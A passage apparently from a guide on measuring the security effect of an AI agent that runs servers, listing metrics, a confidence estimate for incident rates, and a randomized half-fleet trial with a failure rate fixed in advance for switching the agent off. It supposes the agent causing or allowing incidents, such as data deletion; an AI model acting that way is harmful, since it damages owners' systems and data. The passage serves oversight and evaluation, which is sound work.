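- The number of vulnerabilities on the KEV list that are still open on machines outsiders can reach, and for how many days.
- Incidents the agent caused or allowed, along with near misses such as refused requests to delete data. A quiet year proves little. It would take about 150 system-years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a is below 0.02.
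- The number of components, including those the agent brought with it.

These measures can change for reasons unrelated to the agent, especially while attackers' tools are improving. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* deals with part of this problem by recording the date of every change in controls. An owner with many servers can do better by randomly assigning half of them to the agent and leaving the rest with the existing process for three months. Both halves then face the same attackers and new vulnerabilities. The owner should also decide beforehand which failure rate will end the trial, because a team that relies on the agent will find it harder to switch off.
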